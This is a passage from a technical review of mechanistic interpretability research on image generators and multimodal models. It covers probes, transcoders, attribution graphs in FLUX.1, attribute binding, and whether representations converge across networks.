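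The reader for images could do something similar. If it can detect from the activity that the prompt mentioned a chef, it can predict a white jacket without any information about clothes. Yamamoto and colleagues checked this by giving the prompt to a language model. On details the prompt left open, this model did worse than the reader at all three steps, and so did a vision-language model that received both the prompt and the estimated picture. The reader must therefore have used more than the prompt.

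A probe could still infer one visual detail from another. If the activity reveals a beach at sunset, the probe could predict warm light from that alone. A stricter test would use many pictures from the same prompt, pick pairs that differ in a single detail, and check whether the probe can predict that detail. The probes of Zaleska and colleagues come closer to this because they compare pictures from the same general prompts, but those pictures can still differ in several ways at once.

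A correct early answer also doesn't prove that the denoiser has already worked out the scene. *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models* (2024) explains that with the sampling method DDIM, the model, the prompt and the starting noise together determine the final picture. So in principle, a powerful enough reader could carry out the remaining steps itself and describe the finished picture from pure noise. The paper also reports that certain patches in the starting noise influence where objects appear.

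The simplicity of Chen and colleagues' probes is an advantage. A linear probe can compute very little itself, so the denoiser must already have made the outline easy to read. Their intervention also moved the object while the prompt and starting noise stayed the same, so the later steps depend on a description in the denoiser's activity, at least for the outline.

Researchers can also train a generator to write its own descriptions. In *Draw and Tell*, Khan, Chen and Song (2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a small version of FLUX.2. Most of the descriptions mentioned things in the picture, though some missed the main subject. Khan and colleagues argue that a generator must already represent the objects, colours and layout in order to draw them. Their experiment can't confirm this for the original generators, because the training changed them and added more than 500 million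 weights for writing. The generators could also use the prompt when writing the descriptions.

Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that, as with probes, low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent. Their reader received image tokens from only three blocks. They cite Dahary and colleagues, who found that the text tokens in this kind of generator also contain a lot of information about the final picture at early steps. The colour or number of objects could therefore be settled at step 6 in activity that the reader never receives. Researchers could look for this information by training a reader on the text tokens too, or by swapping only the early activity between two runs and checking whether the colour or number changes accordingly.

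## Can a colour or an object be traced from word to picture?

Researchers may use a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for "red" at one layer of a generator and another at a later layer, but the autoencoder doesn't show whether the first activates the second. They need to identify such links to trace a colour from the prompt to the picture. Some links run through attention and others through multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that process each token separately after each attention layer.

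MLPs are hard to trace through. A feature's direction usually involves many of an MLP's neurons, and each neuron responds nonlinearly, so one feature's effect on another can change from prompt to prompt.

### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this in language models by training a substitute for the MLP, called a transcoder. For an input x, it computes

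z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and z lists the strengths of the features. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σ zᵢ

The first term makes the transcoder's output match the MLP's, and the second keeps most features inactive. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so it models a step of the computation.

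Each feature i has a vector eᵢ (a row of W_enc) that determines what activates it, and a vector dᵢ (a column of W_dec) that it adds to the token's activity. Leaving attention and normalisation aside, feature i contributes this much to the input of a later feature j:

zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

If zᵢ is 2, dᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ is (1, −0.5), the dot product of dᵢ and eⱼ is 0.2 and the contribution is 2 · 0.2 = 0.4. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt, because the dot product is a fixed property of the two transcoders.

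Transcoder features seem about as easy to understand as sparse autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to build attribution graphs for language models, which show which features contributed to which others on a single prompt. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted the method to FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion transformer that generates an image in four steps. The model's first 19 blocks have separate MLPs for text and image tokens, and its other 38 process both kinds together. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for text tokens and one for image tokens in each of the first 16 blocks. Each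 transcoder has 49,152 features and also receives the denoising step as an input.

A graph explains one target, such as a "red" feature at one image patch, in one block and at one step. To build it, the researchers run the generator and record its activity. They then hold the attention weights, the divisors that normalise each token's activity, and the set of active features at their recorded values. They also add back each transcoder's error, so the altered model still gives the original output for this prompt.

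With these parts fixed, the target's input h (its value before ReLU) is a plain sum:

h = b + Σ A

Here b is a constant and each A is the contribution of one source. The sources are earlier features, transcoder errors, and the vectors that enter the first block from the prompt and the noisy picture. For a feature with strength z and output vector d,

A = z · (g ⊙ m) · d

where g measures how much h changes when the activity after the source's block changes, m is a set of fixed multipliers in that block, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Because the fixed attention weights still carry information between tokens, a text feature can contribute to an image feature.

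The researchers then treat the most influential sources as new targets and repeat the calculation for up to 1,000 features. This takes about 40 minutes per graph on one NVIDIA H100 processor. Finally, they merge copies of the same feature at different positions and remove weak contributors, which typically reduces the graph for an image target from about 10,000 nodes to 310.

The final graph is far from a complete explanation. For image targets, its features account for 46% of h − b on average. Another 30% comes from transcoder errors and unexplored features, 12% comes directly from the inputs, and the rest comes from contributions too small to keep. For text targets, features account for 84%.

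Mazur and colleagues tested the graphs by removing one feature at a time from the original generator and measuring how other features in the graph changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 in graphs with image targets and 0.55 in those with text targets. Ameisen and colleagues found 0.72 in a similar test on a language model. The graphs are therefore a useful guide to which features affect which, but individual links can be wrong.

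### The prompt's share over four steps

Mazur and colleagues chose 20 pairs of a prompt and an image feature, built a graph for each pair at all four steps, and calculated how much of the total contribution, ignoring signs, came from text tokens. They later repeated this at matching noise levels in FLUX.1 dev (50 steps) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (40 steps).

| Weight of the noise | Text share, FLUX.1 schnell | Text share, FLUX.1 dev | Text share, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
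|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| about 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| about 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| about 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

The high share at the start is unsurprising, because the image patches contain only noise. In FLUX.1 schnell, most of the fall happens between the first and second steps, and the share of links between text and image also drops, from 14.9% to 2.0% over the four steps.

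To test whether this timing affects the picture, the researchers suppressed the text features for "cat" in 36 generations. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, but suppressing them in the last two steps never did. The features and the strength of the change were the same, so the difference must come from the timing. By the third step, the image patches evidently carry enough information about the cat for the model to finish it without those text features.

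The shift is much slower in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the generator that Yamamoto and colleagues studied with their activation reader. Most of the reader's improvement on colours came before the noise weight fell to about 0.77, when the text's share was still roughly 69%. This counts against the idea that the prompt had already lost its influence when the colours became readable, although the 69% is an average over all targets, not just colours.

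### A white stop sign

When the prompt asks for a white stop sign, a black ladybug or a blue pomegranate, FLUX.1 schnell usually draws the object in red. It used the requested colour in only 16.7% of the pictures for these three prompts. Mazur and colleagues traced an image feature that responds to red regions of any object. The text features that feed into it include those for the word "red", for related colours such as orange, and for things that are usually red.

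In the graph for the white stop sign, red features on the words "stop sign" raise the input to the image feature, and features for "white" lower it by less. The request for white therefore reaches the same image feature as the training prior, but the prior has a stronger effect. With clocks that always show 10:10, the pictures alone could not show whether the cause was a strong prior or a weak link to the words. Here, the graph clearly indicates a strong prior.

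The researchers tested this by multiplying a feature's strength by a number, α, while the generator was drawing. An α of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature, and a negative α reverses its contribution. They used an α of −80 for the colour tests. Suppressing only the image feature for red corrected a minority of the pictures. When they also suppressed three of the text features that associate the object with red, 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt had the right colour.

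Changing four features might work better than changing one, no matter which features they are. Mazur and colleagues therefore ran a larger test on eight prompts, with 30 pictures per prompt. They always suppressed the image feature for red, but varied how they chose the three text features to change with it. One person judged the pictures without knowing which method had been used.

| How they chose the three text features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
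|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Image feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Active together with the image feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

For this generator, co-activation, the method in the row above the graph, does nearly as well as the graph, although it only records which features are active together. The graph's lead for the requested colour is not statistically significant. The graph destroyed fewer objects according to the human judge, but when a vision-language model judged the same pictures, that gap shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant. The graph may also have had an advantage, because three of the eight prompts were the ones on which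 its features had already worked.

The graph's lead is clearer in the other two generators. This table covers only the pictures that the vision-language model judged to be red when nothing was changed.

| Generator | Requested colour, graph | Requested colour, co-activation | Destroyed, graph | Destroyed, co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 79.3% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 81.9% | 62.7% | 7.2% | 31.3% |
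| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 65.7% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

In Stable Diffusion 3.5, changing the graph's features still destroyed a third of the objects. An α of −80 is also an extreme change, so a correct picture shows that the feature can influence the colour, but is weaker evidence of how much it normally does.

### Why the blue strawberry disappeared

In FLUX.1 schnell, the graph's features destroyed the object in about 33 of 240 pictures, and 30 of these came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate". For the other seven prompts, the method produced the requested colour about 94% of the time.

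Mazur and colleagues explain that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so suppressing its association with red removes the strawberry too. A stop sign can still be recognised by its shape and lettering. If this is right, the features that seemed to link "strawberry" with a colour also carry part of the object itself. That would fit the earlier finding that, for a diffusion classifier, the word "strawberry" already accounts for the red. But a feature's name comes from a few examples that activate it, and these features may do more than their names suggest. Removing them one at a time with α = 0 would show which ones the strawberry depends on.

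Another test changed a colour that the prompt had named. For "a red apple on a wooden table", suppressing the red features mostly gave a green apple, and amplifying blue features had no visible effect. Doing both gave a blue apple in three of five pictures. The test used only one prompt, but it suggests that amplifying a new colour may not work unless the old one is also suppressed.

### Baseball bats, dogs and cats

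The colour prompts were among the cases found in an exploratory search, in which Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the test succeeded. They report failures, but the cases can't show how often graphs in general lead to a correct explanation.

In one graph, the text features that help produce a baseball bat in the image fall into two groups. Concept features respond to the words "baseball bat", and context features respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove". The researchers suppressed five features of each kind in 48 generations, and three people judged the results.

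| Suppressed features | Shape kept, but no longer a baseball bat | Object replaced or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Context | 87.5% | 6.3% |

Suppressing the context features typically turned the bat into a plain wooden stick, while suppressing the concept features often turned it into something related, such as a ball. Suppressing both left a recognisable bat in only 2.1% of pictures. The object's general shape and its identity as sports equipment therefore depend partly on different features. The measured size of the effect depends on the judge, though. The vision-language model classified many of the sticks as clear bats, and gave a figure of 37.5% instead of 87.5%.

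The prompt "a bat" produced a flying animal in all five pictures, but its graph also contained baseball features, so the network had some activity for the second meaning even though no picture showed it. In a larger set of prompts, amplifying the context features produced the baseball meaning in 33% of pictures at α = 30 and in 70% at α = 100.

A graph can also explain why a feature is inactive, because it breaks down the feature's input even when that input is negative. Using this, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that responds to "dog" and lowers the input of a "cat" image feature. They tested it on 36 generations with dog prompts:

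- Reversing this suppressor feature alone never produced a cat.
- Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 pictures but produced a cat in only one.
- Suppressing the dog features and reversing the suppressor together produced a cat in 36.1%.

This is good evidence that the suppressor affects cats, but weaker evidence that the network normally needs it to keep cats out of dog pictures. The combined test used weaker settings for both groups (−20 for the dog features and −30 for the suppressor, instead of −60), so more than one thing changed. Reversing the suppressor also pushes the picture towards cats, beyond just removing the suppression. A cleaner test would be to set both groups to zero and check whether cats still appear.

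### Which object gets the colour or the place?

For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of a blue image feature included some features for red, which contributed 10 to 100 times less than the main features. Mazur and colleagues suspected that these red features cause colour leakage, in which the cup turns red. To test this, they amplified the red features while generating 80 pictures from prompts with one red and one blue object. At an amplification strength of α = 30, the blue object turned red in 25% of pictures, but in 62.5% the surroundings turned red instead.

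Strong red features should make something red anyway, so this doesn't establish that they cause ordinary leakage. A more convincing test would be to start with pictures in which the cup turned red by itself, remove the weak red features, and see whether the cup turns blue.

The evidence on positions is better. In the graph of a red image feature, "left" features appeared when the prompt put a red house on the left and a blue car on the right, and "right" features appeared when the two objects swapped places. These text features were active across whole phrases, such as "red house on the left". FLUX.1 uses a T5 text encoder, so the result resembles the finding in the small model, where T5's vector for a shape already contained its position.

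Moderately weakening "left" and strengthening "right" (α = −10 and 10) moved the red object to the right half in 85% of pictures. The opposite change didn't alter the layout in 97.5%, as expected for an object already on the left. But these interventions work only within a narrow range. At three times the strength, 59 of 80 pictures became unrecognisable. The researchers found no clear position features among the image tokens, so the graphs don't show how the word "left" selects particular patches.

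### Watercolour, five apples and a room without a cat

The graph of a watercolour feature contained nothing related to the depicted object. Its main sources were image features for properties such as steam and bright mixed colours, and text features for haze and pastel shades. Strengthening or weakening five of these features together made a picture of a cat look more or less like a watercolour while the cat stayed the same. This suggests the network can build a style from simpler visual properties and keep it separate from the subject. The example is only an illustration, since the researchers had no blind ratings for it and "watercolour" has fewer typical subjects than an artist's name.

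For counting, the researchers found an image feature that was about five times as strong for five apples as for one, but about equally strong for three and five. The feature seems to represent "several" more than an exact number. In the text, "five apples" activated a mixture of features for numbers from two to eight. The researchers then amplified the features for one number at a time on prompts that asked for five objects.

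| Amplified number | Average number of objects drawn |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Larger numbers produced more objects, but amplifying "five" moved the average further from five. The features followed the order of the numbers but didn't set an exact count. The experiment doesn't show that the mixture in the text causes counting errors, because the generator may also fail to place the right number of objects.

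Negation failed more clearly. For prompts like "a room without a cat", a text feature for emptiness responded to "without", but amplifying it and related features only raised the share of pictures without a cat from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for the cat removed it every time. Similarly, the best result for "a bicycle with square wheels" was a square outline around wheels that stayed round.

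Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text tokens represent these requests correctly but the information doesn't reach the image. It is plausible that the information doesn't reach the image, but the evidence doesn't show that the tokens represent the requests correctly. A feature that responds to "without" may represent emptiness in general rather than the absence of this particular cat.

### Why that patch and not another?

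The graphs hold the attention weights fixed, so they can show that information about "red" reached the cube's patches, but not why those patches attended to "red" and the sphere's did not. This is often the step that needs explaining in binding. The study of spatial relations in small models examined how attention heads calculate their scores, so it could explain part of this step.

Language models have the same problem. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The original kind of graph shows that the model's answer, "Sally", came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model looked there. Their extension breaks an attention score into contributions from pairs of features:

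aᵢ · bⱼ · (fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ)

Here fᵢ is a feature of the receiving token, fⱼ is a feature of the supplying token, aᵢ and bⱼ are their strengths, and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. In a generator, fᵢ might mark a patch as part of the cube and fⱼ might mark "red" as the cube's colour. If such a pair explained most of the score, and removing either feature made the colour appear elsewhere, researchers would have traced the binding itself.

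They would also need to look further into the network. The graphs cover 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks, and the effect of every intervention passes through the other 41 before it reaches the picture. A colour could therefore reach the right patches in the traced blocks and still change afterwards, or reach the wrong patches and be corrected later.

Even in the blocks it covers, a transcoder may get the right output in a different way from the MLP. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed this with a function that removes minus signs. When one example appeared often in the training data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, although the function treats that example like any other. Red stop signs are common in pictures, so a "stop sign" feature could similarly reflect, in part, the transcoder's training data. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn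 Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports another error, in which transcoders that write to several layers at once replace a chain of steps with a sum of single steps. Mazur and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each block, which makes this second error less likely. Their removal tests in the unaltered generator offer some protection against both errors.

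## Do the findings carry over to other AI systems?

Most of the generators examined so far use a denoiser to turn a text prompt into a picture. Newer generators also accept pictures as input or share a network with a language model, and most AI systems don't generate images. A mechanism found in one generator is stronger evidence about AI systems in general if it also appears in systems with different designs and training.

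### Editors that take a reference picture

FLUX.2 can edit a picture as well as draw a new one. It puts the tokens of the instruction, the reference picture and the new picture into one sequence, so each can attend to the others. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (May 2026), Ge, Gandikota and colleagues studied how properties of the reference reach the new picture. They ran 2,875 edits with instructions that never named the property of interest. For example, they gave the model a plain green picture and asked for a chair "in this color".

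One experiment prevented either the text tokens or the new picture's tokens from attending to the reference. Another copied the text tokens' activity from one edit into a second edit with the same instruction but a different reference. A language model judged the results.

| Change to the model | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text can't attend to the reference: property lost | 86% | 97% | 46% |
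| New picture can't attend to the reference: property lost | 13% | 16% | 77% |
| All text tokens copied: property transferred | 92% | 88% | 1% |
| Only padding tokens copied: property transferred | 85% | 82% | 0% |
| Only instruction tokens copied: property transferred | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Colour and style therefore travel mostly through the text tokens, mainly the padding. When Ge and colleagues removed the reference partway through the network, both properties still appeared, as long as the text tokens had passed through enough layers to absorb them.

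Ge and colleagues conclude that information about a person's identity does not pass through the text tokens at all. The copying experiment supports this, but cutting the text tokens off from the reference still destroyed identity in 46% of edits. The text tokens did carry general traits such as race, and the judge may have counted these as part of identity.

The finding that information doesn't stay with its own word carries over from FLUX.1 to FLUX.2. In FLUX.1, padding tokens picked up information about the prompt during denoising, and in FLUX.2 they also pick up information from a picture. How picture information reaches the text vectors depends on the model's design. Qwen-Image-Edit's text encoder receives the reference picture directly, so its text vectors contain information about the picture from the start.

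Ge and colleagues call this process binding, but each colour test had only one object and one colour. So the results don't show how FLUX.2 would match each colour to the right object when asked for a red cube and a blue sphere.

### Generators that emit tokens or share a network

Some generators first predict the image tokens of a small, coarse version of the picture, then add detail at larger scales. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked the positions in such models by how much a concept's words contribute to them, much as Zarei and colleagues ranked blocks for artists' names. Concepts first appeared at coarse scales and at few positions. This resembles diffusion models, which form coarse structure in their early steps.

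Jiang and colleagues then gave only the top 5% of positions a neutral prompt, such as "a person" in place of "The Batman". In the generator Infinity, this reduced detections of violence on a set of risky prompts from 1,282 to 251. But it also raised the Fréchet distance on ordinary captions from 29 to 46, so those positions evidently affect other content too.

Chameleon and Emu3 use a single transformer for both text and pictures, but Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Narrow Gate* that the representations of text and image tokens stay far apart. In Chameleon, the vectors for the two kinds of token remained almost at right angles in every layer. This suggests that the model does not use one representation of a cat for both reading and drawing.

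In Chameleon, information about the picture reached the text mainly through one token, which marks the end of the image. Blocking the text's access to that token cut the model's captioning score from 0.48 to 0.04, while blocking access to all the other image tokens cut it only to 0.27. Replacing the token's activity with its activity for a picture of another animal changed the model's answer about 90% of the time.

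In LLaVA, which adds vision to an existing language model, text and image vectors instead became more alike in later layers, and captions hardly depended on the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues suggest that the separation in the other models comes from training one model from scratch to produce both text and images, and from image tokens that describe local detail. *Understand Before You Generate* (2025) notes that such tokens can change completely when an object undergoes a simple transformation. Serra and colleagues studied only how images influence text, so a shared concept could still play a role when those models generate images.

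*What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared the representations that six combined models use to generate pictures with those they use to understand them. The comparison used 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed slightly in an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. The control was a meaningless change of the same size in the same part of the picture. The representations used for generation were more sensitive to the meaningful change in all 24 combinations of model and type of change.

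This doesn't show that drawing gives a model better concepts. Many combined models use two encoders: one for understanding, trained to match pictures with language, and one for generation, trained to compress pictures. The second preserves more detail from the start, so part of the difference probably comes from the encoders. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), it is unclear whether combined models gain consistency from a shared representation or merely put two abilities into one system.

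### What outsiders can't examine

With closed systems such as OpenAI's GPT-Image, outsiders can't train probes, block attention or copy activity between runs. The system may also change the prompt before it reaches the image model. Outsiders can still study how the system's abilities work together.

In *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had six open models describe a picture, draw a new one from the description, and answer questions about the original using only the new picture. On questions about text in pictures, UniWorld-V1's score fell from 81% with the original to 29% with its own drawing. OmniGen2's score fell less, from 79% to 57%.

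Zhang and colleagues also replaced individual stages. Replacing UniWorld-V1's drawing stage raised its score by 39 points, while replacing its description stage lowered it by 3. The drawing stage therefore caused most of the loss. The same approach could work with a closed system that accepts pictures, but it can't show whether the text encoder, the attention or something else made the drawing stage fail.

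### Which patches belong together?

A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and analyses them without drawing anything. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether these networks represent which patches belong to the same object. For two patches with activity x and y, their best probe computes

P(same object) = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

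where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and σ turns the result into a probability. The probe multiplies properties of one patch by properties of the other, so it can detect a match.

A linear probe can only sum the scores of individual patches. If object A's patches score f(A) and object B's score f(B), a mixed pair scores f(A) + f(B). That is halfway between the scores of the two matching pairs, 2f(A) and 2f(B), so no choice of f can put the mixed pair below both. The linear probe also did much worse in practice.

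The table shows the better probe's accuracy on networks trained in different ways. Always answering "different objects" would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Network | Training task | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give consistent outputs for altered views of a picture | 90.2% |
| Supervised | Name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

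All four are vision transformers, so the design alone doesn't produce this kind of grouping. MAE's task is the most like a denoiser's, because both learn to restore damaged pictures. A denoiser has captions to help it, but MAE's weak result is a reason not to assume that denoisers group patches as well as DINOv2 does. Hemmat and colleagues improved a generator by making its activity more like a vision network's, which would fit with denoisers grouping patches less well.

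In DINOv2, the signal was strongest after the middle layers. In a test picture with several red cars, the middle layers distinguished the cars from one another, while later layers increasingly grouped them together as cars. When Li and colleagues randomly shuffled the part of the activity that the probe reads, the network's score for separating individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. This suggests the information is useful, though the shuffling may also have removed other information. They say they haven't established that object binding causes good performance.

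Besides grouping patches, a generator has to match words in the prompt to objects. The probe can show that two patches belong to the same cube, but not that "red" in the prompt refers to that cube.

### Labels that tie words together

A language model that reads about a green square and a blue circle has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that the larger models in two families, LLaMA and Pythia, attach a matching label, or binding ID, to the two members of each pair. For the k-th pair, the activity at the attribute is approximately

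f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the attribute itself and b(k) is the label. The object has a corresponding label, and the model answers a question about the square by finding the attribute whose label matches.

Most of the experiments used short texts, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the average activity at the first country from the average activity at the second. Over many examples the countries cancel out, which leaves the difference between the labels, b(1) − b(0). They used this difference to swap the two countries' labels.

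The model began to place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the people's labels as well restored it to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Label differences from a task about coloured shapes also worked fairly well in the task about countries, with 71% accuracy on three pairs, compared with 33% for guessing.

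Language models also bind in other ways. Feng and Steinhardt found that a model used a different mechanism on one question-answering task. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that looking up an answer by its pair's position in a list becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists. The nine models tested also searched by content, for example by finding the pair that contains "pie", or used a direct pointer to the answer.

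### How pictures change a language model

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues showed in *Seeing to Generalize* (February 2026) that training on pictures can change which mechanism a model uses. They trained a small transformer to read a list of coloured shapes and a second list that pairs each shape with an item, then name the item that goes with a given colour. It learned lists of up to eight shapes perfectly but was right only 37.2% of the time on longer ones. They then trained it on the same task with pictures of the shapes in place of the first list, and later on a mixture of pictures and text. Its accuracy on longer lists of text rose to 69.5%, although it had never trained on more than eight shapes.

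Buzeta and colleagues swapped activity between runs in which the two mechanisms would give different answers. The text-only model relied almost entirely on a pair's place in the list, while the models trained on pictures mainly used content. The picture-trained models copied the colour into the shape's token, so a probe could detect "green" at "circle". Buzeta and colleagues suggest that these models rely on content because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position is useless for finding it again.

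Pictures also take up more tokens than words, so the model was trained on longer inputs. Training on text with meaningless tokens inserted between the pairs raised accuracy to 57.5% without any pictures, so input length explains only part of the improvement.

Alibaba's Qwen language models and their vision versions differed in the same direction. The ratio of content-based to position-based retrieval was 1.82 in Qwen 3 and 2.46 in Qwen 3-VL, but the difference was much smaller in Qwen 2.5 (1.22 for the language model and 1.28 for the vision version). The vision versions may differ from the originals in other ways besides their training on pictures. They also take pictures as input but don't generate them, and learning to generate pictures may have a different effect.

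### Similar mechanisms or similar methods?

The clearest similarity is that several networks copy information about an object into that object's token. Buzeta and colleagues' model does this with colours, and T5 does the same with spatial relations in one of the two small circuits that Wang, Fan and Pan traced. But both are transformers processing text, so this may be a common way to handle sentences, and we may learn little from it about how generators combine concepts in the picture itself.

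The other circuit, in which one attention head marks patches for a later head to use, is more like a binding ID. Many binding IDs work across different objects and tasks, but nobody has shown that these marks do.

The mechanisms also depend on training. In Buzeta and colleagues' experiments, the choice of image encoder and the random starting weights both affected whether the model used the colour or the shape to find the answer. Two models with the same design and task can therefore learn different circuits.

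Some of the similarity may come from the methods, because researchers who describe every network in the same terms are likely to find that the networks look alike. Li and colleagues followed Feng and Steinhardt in assuming that a patch's activity is the sum of a feature part and a binding part. Buzeta and colleagues used the categories and tests from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that most recent methods for aligning representations or extracting concepts implicitly assume that networks recover a common underlying source.

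But these methods don't always give the same result. The probe that worked on DINOv2 found little in MAE, random vectors failed to swap the labels, and the same test gave opposite results for Buzeta and colleagues' two kinds of model. So the similarities probably aren't just a product of the methods, though the methods could still miss a mechanism that fits none of the categories.

### Do all these networks converge?

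In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which describes a much broader kind of similarity. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), it holds that as networks grow, their representations of different kinds of data become more alike, which suggests that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis is right, findings about one generator could apply to very different systems.

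A common measure is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that are the same in two networks. If 4 of 10 match, the score is 0.4. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with another measure, CKA. It also argues that the result depends on the test data as well as the networks, and that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to.

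There is little evidence from image generators. *UniFork* (2025) used the neighbour measure to compare image features with prompts, layer by layer. Separate models for generating and understanding images showed different patterns. In Emu3, which learned both tasks, the two patterns nearly overlapped, but *UniFork* interprets this as a compromise between the tasks rather than convergence on a better representation.

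*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) tested this more directly. It assigned each word the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. The vectors in language and vision models mostly matched after a rotation, which changes their directions but keeps the angles between them. When the researchers rotated a word's vector from a text-only language model into an image generator's text input, they changed which object the generator drew.

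This shows that the vector has a similar meaning in both systems, but the vector entered through the text input. Many generators get that input from a language model, so the experiment may mainly show a similarity between two text networks. Adding the rotated vector to the image patches would test the denoiser better. Even if that worked, it would show only that the networks share a representation of "cube" or "red", not that they attach "red" to the cube in the same way.
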